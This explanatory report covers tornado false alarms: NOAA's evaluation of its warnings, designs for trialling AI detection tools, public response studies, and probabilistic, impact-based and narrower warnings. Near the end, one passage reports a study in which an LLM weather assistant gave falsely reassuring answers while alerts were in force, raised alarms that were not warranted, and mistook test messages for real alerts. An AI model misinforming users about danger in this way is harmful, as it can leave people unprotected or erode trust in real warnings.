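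NOAA disagreed in part, objecting to the use of deaths and economic losses as measures of performance. It argued that warnings can do little to prevent damage to buildings, and that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, so a measure based on deaths would depend on very few events. This is a fair objection, since random variation in annual deaths would hide any effect of a new tool. NOAA offered to test such a measure internally, but suggested measuring how well warnings inform people's decisions instead. It also said it would consider assessing the warning system "from a decision-theoretic basis", which could mean something like the cost-loss rule.

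Since then, NOAA does not appear to have published an evaluation of any of the ten projects. NOAA's *Using Quick Response Surveys to Build a Public Perception and Response Database* (2025), an August request to extend its survey programme, says local offices will keep sending online questionnaires soon after tornadoes and other hazards, with about 33,700 responses expected each year. But the agency has stopped its longitudinal Weather and Society surveys, the part of the programme designed to follow changes over time.

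A Senate bill, S. 258, would have the NWS develop measures of how well its messages inform action and encourage people to respond. The problem of measuring effects also extends beyond tornadoes. Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (January 2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office had asked the agency to set measurable goals for its AI translation of forecasts. NOAA agreed to update its plan.

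### What a sound check would need

A new tool should first run on live radar at every office and record a probability for every patch of rotation, without showing forecasters the results. Developers could then check its calibration by region, storm type and distance from the radar, and see which extra warnings it would have prompted. Holiday and colleagues' test of TORP was a limited version of this.

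A silent run would also help measure human skill, because its complete log of rotating storms, including those with no warning, would replace much of the guesswork in Brooks and Correia's estimate.

A silent run can't show how forecasters will use the tool, so the next step is to introduce it in stages. The NWS could divide its 122 offices into six groups of about 20 and give the tool to one more group every six months, in random order. If offices volunteered to go first, the most enthusiastic ones would make the tool look better than it is. Offices with and without the tool would face the same quiet springs, staff cuts and policy changes, so these wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the tool. Comparing each office with its own past would also account for lasting differences between offices.

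Even with this design, it might take several years to confirm a five-point drop in the false alarm ratio, the size Holiday and colleagues' data suggest for using TORP as a veto. If half the offices had the tool for a year, each half would issue about 1,500 warnings, and chance alone could make their ratios differ by about three points. The margin would be wider in practice because false alarms cluster in outbreaks. The developers would also have to avoid major changes to the tool during the trial, or at least record when they made them.

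The trial should report hits and false alarms together, because a tool can detect more tornadoes by warning more often. It should also account for how difficult the weather was to forecast. WeatherNation's *New Rating System Charts a Path to Improved Tornado Forecasts* describes a method for doing this. Researchers who applied it to tornadoes from 2003 to 2017 found that at night, detection rates were lower and false alarms more common than the conditions would suggest. A tool could improve the national average without helping people who are asleep when the storm arrives.

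Damage surveyors should not know what probability the tool gave. If they knew it was 80%, they might search harder, as Glahn warned, and the tool would get credit for a weak tornado they would otherwise have missed.

### Measuring how the public responds

Tornado Tales, an online survey run by the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), is one attempt to collect the missing evidence. NOAA (2024) reported that researchers usually study only the most violent tornadoes, and that no generalisable information existed on how people respond to real warnings. Anyone who has been in or near a tornado, received a tornado warning or worried about a tornado during a strong storm can report what they heard, understood and did. NSSL was still seeking participants in August 2025 (*Tornado Tales*, 2025).

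The first version of the survey ran from February 2023 to May 2024 and drew 234 responses, according to an abstract by Maciag. Most respondents had received a warning and said they sheltered after it. But people who seek out a tornado survey probably care more about the weather than most people do, and the sample averages fewer than two responses per NWS office. The survey is also anonymous, so researchers can't easily ask the same household again after its next false alarm.

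NOAA's *Tornado Response Survey*, the NWS's own questionnaire, could supply larger samples. It asks people whether they sheltered, where and how soon after the warning, and how much distrust of the warning influenced them. It also asks for their postal code and nearest intersection, which researchers could match with the official record of warnings and false alarms at that spot, avoiding the county averages that weakened Trainor's and Lim's studies. However, it doesn't ask about earlier false alarms, and people mostly reach it through links that NWS offices and their partners post or email, so it will tend to miss those who ignore official messages.

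To detect a drop in sheltering from 50% to 47%, as in the earlier example based on Trainor and colleagues' survey, researchers would need about 4,300 people under warnings in each of two groups. They could recruit a panel of randomly chosen households in the areas served by the trial offices, and interview them before the tool arrived and again after later warnings. They could then see whether people who experience more false alarms change their behaviour, and whether the change is larger where forecasters have the tool.

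## Can warnings be worded and aimed so that false alarms do less harm?

Better wording and targeting can probably reduce the harm from false alarms, but most of the evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and researchers have rarely checked whether a redesigned warning gets more people into shelter. In one experiment, adding a probability to weather advice improved people's decisions more than removing some of the false alarms did. But people who see a low probability may not act, even when the danger is severe enough to justify acting. Warning smaller areas would spare many people a false alarm but could leave out someone in the tornado's path.

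### Telling people the probability

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested both remedies in the same task. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on 60 simulated nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

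A computer aid advised most of the students whether to salt the roads. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the false alarm ratio by changing how likely a freeze had to be before the aid advised salting. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Aid advises salt at | Nights with that advice | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
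| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Some students saw the temperature forecast and the advice, others also saw the probability of freezing, and a comparison group saw only the temperature forecast. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost so that luck did not affect the score. The expected cost was $1,000 for salting and $5,000 times the probability of freezing for not salting. Students also rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. The results below cover 354 students.

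| Aid advises salt at | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

At the 20% threshold, adding the probability cut the cost by $59 a night. Students would have done best by following the aid's advice every night, which would have cost $920, and the probability closed about 45% of the gap between that and what they did. It also made them more likely to follow the advice. Their decisions matched the advice 11% more often than the comparison group's happened to when they didn't see the probability, and 20% more often when they did. Trust rose by 0.4 points, although this could be chance.

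Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing a probability saved only $16 a night and left compliance unchanged. None of the differences was statistically significant. This was a weak test of the cry-wolf effect because the false alarm ratio fell only from 64% to 60%.

The effect is clearer across the full range of thresholds. Students whose warnings were false 68% of the time did no better than the comparison group, which had no advice, unless they also saw the probability. Across both formats, average trust rose from 2.3 to 2.8 as the false alarm ratio fell from 68% to 53%. Yet the students with the fewest false alarms followed the advice no more often than expected by chance. Their aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes, so ignoring it was often sensible.

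The experiment covers a narrower and lower range of false alarm ratios than tornado warnings do, and the students found out after every decision whether they had been right. Losing play money is also very different from losing a house. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments with the same task, students who got a run of inaccurate forecasts before a run of accurate ones did not regain the trust they had lost. If tornado warnings work the same way, an AI tool that performed badly in its first season could leave residents distrustful even after its developers had fixed it. Including a probability helped protect both trust and decisions when the forecasts were poor.

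### When a low probability discourages action

The students in that experiment faced frequent, moderate risks, whereas tornadoes are rare and extreme. LeClerc's next experiment tested a rare event, and this time giving a probability hurt rather than helped. The roads also needed a special salt on any night when the temperature fell to 0°F or below. The special salt cost $2,000 and the penalty for going without it was $12,000, so it was worth using when the chance of extreme cold was at least 17%. On one night late in the first month, the chance was 10%, 17%, 24% or 31%, depending on the group.

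LeClerc gave each of 286 students one of three kinds of forecast. The first gave only a temperature, such as 2°F. The second added the probability, and the third instead gave odds relative to a typical winter night, such as "13.5 times greater".

| Chance of extreme cold | Used special salt: temperature only | With probability | With relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (not worth it) | 28% | 15% | 41% |
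| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

When the chance was 31%, students who saw the probability were about a third as likely to protect the roads as those who saw only a temperature. Perhaps they took 31% to mean "probably not", while 2°F seemed dangerously close to zero. Relative odds led far more students to protect the roads, including many who should not have. On ordinary nights, students who saw relative odds also made worse decisions than those who saw probabilities, and trusted the forecasts less.

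The chance that a tornado will strike a particular house is much lower than any in this experiment. With the invented but ordinary numbers used earlier, it is about 1 in 800 for a house under a warning. An average house is under a warning about once every five years, so it would be struck about once in 4,000 years, or in about one half-hour out of 70 million. A warning therefore raises the risk for the next half-hour to nearly 90,000 times the average. (The multiple would be smaller if it included tornadoes that strike without a warning.) Both figures describe the same danger, but LeClerc's results suggest that many people told "1 in 800" would stay where they are, while people told "90,000 times the usual risk" might go to the basement, even when a trip to a distant shelter isn't worthwhile.

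The low probability is useful to some people, such as those who would have to drive to shelter at night. As a compromise, warnings could give the advice first and the probability second. Students in LeClerc's winter experiments did best when they had both, and the advice partly offset their reluctance to act on low probabilities. But those experiments didn't combine advice with a probability for a rare, extreme event, as a tornado warning would have to.

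### A moving map of probabilities

NOAA has been developing Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI), a system that could replace or supplement the yes-or-no warning. Forecasters have tested it at the Hazardous Weather Testbed since 2008, including a version with software-suggested probabilities between 2014 and 2017.

A forecaster using PHI outlines a storm and draws a curve showing the chance of a tornado in each five-minute period, usually for the next hour. The software moves the outline along the storm's expected path and turns the curve into a map of probabilities. According to Stumpf, Karstens and Rothfusz, in *Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)*, different users could receive warnings at different probabilities. For example, a nursing home that needs 30 minutes to move its residents might ask for an alert at 10%, and a family with a basement might ask for one at 30%. The nursing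 home would get more false alarms because it chose the lower threshold.

Risk varies within a warned area, but the standard warning implies that it is the same throughout, as Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues (2020) note in *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*. A later study, *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, compared the standard outline with five maps that showed probabilities, two using colour and three using only numbers. In both experiments, people understood the likelihood of a tornado better when shown probabilities.

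People who understand their risk better won't necessarily shelter more, and in some places they should shelter less. Someone at the edge of the warned area who learns that the chance of a tornado there is 5% may reasonably decide not to shelter. Fewer people would then shelter unnecessarily, but some could be left unprotected if the storm turned. The people with the least time to react would also have to interpret a map before they moved.

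Forecasters have had mixed experiences with PHI. *Tornado Warning Decision Making with the Probabilistic Hazard Information Tool*, by Gillespie, LaDue and Karstens, analyses a trial with nine forecasters, one of whom issued an advisory, a level below a warning, 19 minutes before a brief tornado. Earlier participants had said that having the option of an advisory put less pressure on them to warn, so PHI could prevent some false alarms by letting forecasters issue an advisory for a doubtful storm instead. But tornadoes were the most mentally demanding hazard, and some participants complained of sore hands from constant clicking.

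The probabilities also changed quickly. One forecaster updated a single storm's outline 16 times. New radar scans kept contradicting the last update, so the forecaster held the probability at 40% to 60% for a while because conditions favoured a tornado. A family watching that number rise and fall might wait for it to settle. If every update also triggered a phone alert, PHI could create the kind of overload that tornado warnings have so far largely avoided.

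### Grading warnings by severity

The NWS already grades some warnings by the damage a storm could do. These impact-based warnings carry tags such as "considerable" or "destructive". A thunderstorm warning can get the destructive tag if the storm could produce hail 2.75 inches across or winds of 80 mph.

Two studies cited by Ellis and colleagues, one by Casteel and one by Ripberger and colleagues, found that people were more likely to take protective action after impact-based warnings than after ordinary ones. Residents of Abilene, Texas, also found tags for hail size and wind speed useful after a severe hailstorm. However, emergency managers have pointed out that the tags convey urgency but not how confident the forecasters are. A "destructive" storm may be unlikely to damage a given address.

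Severity tags can also make the untagged warnings less credible. Suppose an office issues 100 tornado warnings, 30 of which are followed by a tornado, and gives its strongest wording to ten of them. If eight of those ten are correct, the strong warnings have a false alarm ratio of 20%. But the other 90 warnings now include 22 correct ones, so their ratio rises from 70% to 76%. People who learn to wait for the strongest wording would ignore 22 of the 30 warnings that are followed by a tornado. Those tornadoes would tend to be weaker, but forecasters can't reliably judge a tornado's strength in advance.

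Strong wording may also become less effective if forecasters use it more often. If the same office used it in 30 warnings and 15 verified, half of its strongest warnings would be false alarms. So far, only 3% of tornado emergencies have been false alarms. Nobody appears to have tracked how a town responds to its third or fourth emergency, so it is unclear whether their effect comes from the wording or from their rarity.

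The "tornado possible" tag on thunderstorm warnings lets forecasters mention a tornado without issuing a tornado warning. Ellis and colleagues cite interviews in which NWS meteorologists said they may use the tag instead of a tornado warning for disorganised storms, where strong winds are the larger threat and any tornado would probably be brief and weak. An office could do the same for storms to which an AI tool gives a middling probability of a tornado, and its official false alarm ratio would fall at once.

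The danger is that almost nobody notices the tag. During the Knoxville tornado of 2023, it had little influence on what residents expected, and one weathercaster said it was easy to miss "in the heat of the moment". The researchers suggest that the NWS point out the tag in its private chat with broadcasters. That might help viewers, but far more surveyed residents received the thunderstorm warning by automated phone message (39%) than from television (6% to 7%). Unless the phone message itself mentions the tornado, replacing a tornado warning with a tag would spare residents some false alarms but also leave them without some correct warnings.

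### Warning fewer people

Most people under a correct warning are nowhere near the tornado. In the earlier example, the tornado crossed less than half of one percent of the 200 square miles under warning. That figure understates the area that needed a warning, because people just outside the path also need to shelter and forecasters can't predict the path exactly.

Stumpf and colleagues allow for this with a safety margin. They divide the map into one-kilometre squares and count a square as correctly warned if the tornado passes within five kilometres of it. In the example, a five-kilometre margin around the tornado's five-mile track covers about 61 square miles. They call the other 139 square miles, or 69% of the warned area, the false alarm area. A perfectly placed warning could therefore leave out more than two-thirds of the area and still cover everyone within three miles of the tornado.

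Halving the area of every warning would halve how often an average household was warned, from about once in five years to once in ten. If the smaller warnings still covered the same tornadoes, the chance that a given warned house was struck would double, from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 400. Residents would have fewer reasons to conclude that tornadoes always miss them. Gillespie and colleagues note that people who have been under warnings without being hit can reasonably question the system, and may then not recognize when they are in danger.

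The official scoring discourages forecasters from drawing smaller warnings. A single tornado anywhere inside the warned area makes the whole warning count as correct, however large the area, and a large false alarm counts the same as a small one. Stumpf and colleagues point out that forecasters can improve their detection and lead-time scores by "casting a wide net", with little effect on the false alarm ratio. Smaller warnings would also miss some tornadoes that larger ones would have covered. If a tornado touched down a mile outside the smaller area, the office would record both a false alarm and a missed tornado, and some of the people in its path would have had no warning.

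Moving the warned area with the storm would reduce the time people spend sheltering. Suppose a storm takes 30 minutes to cross a 20-mile warning area at 40 mph. A house halfway along gets 15 minutes' notice, then stays under the warning for 15 minutes after the storm has passed. Forecasters can already trim the area behind the storm, but to extend it forward they must issue a new warning. A moving area would be trimmed and extended continuously, so houses ahead of the storm would get steadier notice. If this halved the average time spent sheltering, each false alarm would do half as much harm. By the cost-loss rule, forecasters could then justify warning at a lower probability of a tornado, so people might get shorter but more frequent false alarms.

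Phone alerts make narrower warnings practical, because a phone that knows its location can sound only when it is inside the warning outline. An outdoor siren can't distinguish between streets. But many people learn about a tornado from someone else, and narrower alerts would reach fewer people who could warn others. The woman in Adel, Georgia, who kept phoning until her daughter woke up might not have called if the alert had gone only to her daughter's phone.

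### Telling people afterwards what happened

When a warning expires without a tornado, the NWS doesn't tell residents why it was issued or how close they came to being hit. A short follow-up could say, "The tornado warning has ended. Radar showed strong rotation two miles north of town, but we have no reports of a tornado. You can leave your shelter." This might persuade people that the forecasters had good reason to warn, especially after a near miss.

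*Are we safe yet?* (2025) is the best available test, though it covered hazards other than tornadoes. In an online experiment, 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, read an emergency alert about an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire. Some then received a message saying that the alert had ended, others received one saying that the danger had passed and what they could now do, and the rest received nothing. Either message reduced fear and anger and made the senders seem more credible and open. The message about the danger and what to do generally worked better than the one about the alert's status, which is the kind agencies usually send if they send any.

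The experiment didn't measure whether people would respond to the next alert, and its scenarios were imaginary. An explanation may also help less than its writers hope. In LeClerc's winter experiments, telling students how the aid produced its advice, as an analysis or as a story, improved neither their decisions nor their trust. But those explanations described a general method, whereas a tornado follow-up would describe a storm people had just been through.

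Follow-up messages after each warning could make false alarms more noticeable. Lim and colleagues found that people had little idea of their county's false alarm ratio, and the messages would make it plain. Some people would appreciate the honesty, but others might learn for the first time that most warnings are false alarms.

Another problem is that the NWS often doesn't know within an hour whether there was a tornado. Damage surveys can take days, as they did in northern Arizona in October 2026, so a message that announced a false alarm too soon could be wrong. It would be safer to say that there were no reports so far and to publish the final result later, where people could look it up without getting another phone alert.

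### Alerts that AI writes

AI now helps write and translate alerts as well as detect tornadoes. In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), experts say that most emergency management agencies bar staff from using generative AI but that its use is probably already widespread. Officials often write in jargon or leave out information they assume people know. A chatbot could help with both problems, but it could also introduce errors. After Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, an Alabama emergency manager published a chatbot-made graphic of the wind threat that was meteorologically inaccurate.

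An AI assistant can also mislead people who ask it about the weather. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested a system built on Anthropic's Claude on 69 cases in which a real NWS alert was in force. Without access to the alerts, the assistant gave falsely reassuring answers in 26 cases (38%). Telling it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts didn't help, and it gave such answers in 31 cases (45%). With the alerts supplied, it gave no false reassurance.

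However, access to alerts led the assistant to raise false alarms. With a neutral prompt, it raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases that had no alert in force (87.5%). More careful instructions cut that to zero. Fadurudeen also found that such a system can mistake an NWS test message for a real alert, which would give users a false alarm that no forecaster had issued. Only one person labelled the answers, and the test didn't measure how users reacted to them. Still, an unofficial assistant that raises needless alarms could damage trust in tornado warnings, since users may not remember where an alarm came from.

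### Do people trust AI alerts, and whom do they blame?

People generally say they trust official or human sources more than AI. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, which ran two online experiments with 599 residents of China, found that participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When the two agreed, participants trusted the warnings more and had a stronger intention to protect themselves. When they conflicted, participants tended to follow whichever gave the higher level of warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. An AI app that warned when the NWS had not might therefore persuade people to shelter, and repeated false alarms from the app could waste their time even if the NWS's own false alarm record improved.

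Krings (2025), in *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*, describes a similar preference in an experiment on corporate crises. A researcher wrote all the messages, but participants found them more credible when the label credited a person. Labels may matter less outside the laboratory, where people can overlook them. In a German experiment with nutrition advice, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, the AI label had little effect on how people rated the text, and only about 42% of those who read the AI-labelled version recalled any mention of a source.

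Trust in AI also varies between communities. Researchers in Austin, Texas, surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean about AI-generated emergency messages, and one of the researchers said that receptivity to AI "is not uniform across populations" (Texas Connect, 2025). This matters for the NWS's AI translations, because people who can't read the English warning are least likely to spot a mistake. Human review may reassure some of them. In *Building trust in AI during crises*, Cheng found that people trusted AI-made crisis messages more when the sender disclosed the use of AI and kept a person in charge.

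None of these studies shows whether people blame an AI's false alarm more than a forecaster's. A conference paper, *To run or not to run*, proposed a closer test in July 2025. It would show 420 people a hurricane alert credited to either an AI or a person, with or without a mistake in the shelter's address. Based on earlier work on AI failures in high-stakes settings, the researchers expected an AI's mistake to damage trust more than a person's, but the abstract reports no results. A wrong address also differs from a false alarm because the sender could have checked it.

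Some evidence suggests that people forgive machines too easily. In a virtual reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five participants followed an AI robot into simulated mortal danger after watching it get lost and admit its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. The same tolerance may not extend to phone alerts, because people can only remember an alert that proved false, while a robot guiding them through a burning building is present and gives them something to follow.

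At present, the public would rarely know that AI had contributed to a false tornado warning. A forecaster decides whether to warn, the warning carries the NWS's name, and its text does not mention TORP. Blame would fall on the agency, as it does now. Cameron Piercy, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, told Krings that "the public can't hang responsibility on a machine". If news reports attributed false alarms to AI, residents could distrust the tool, the forecasters who relied on it, or both.

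In a pilot project described in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), municipal staff asked who would be responsible if an AI recommendation was wrong. The developers began to log the time, model version and data sources behind each recommendation, and staff trust rose to an average of 4.4 out of 5. If the NWS kept a similar log, a local office could explain after a false alarm whether the software had misread the storm or the forecaster had accepted a known risk.
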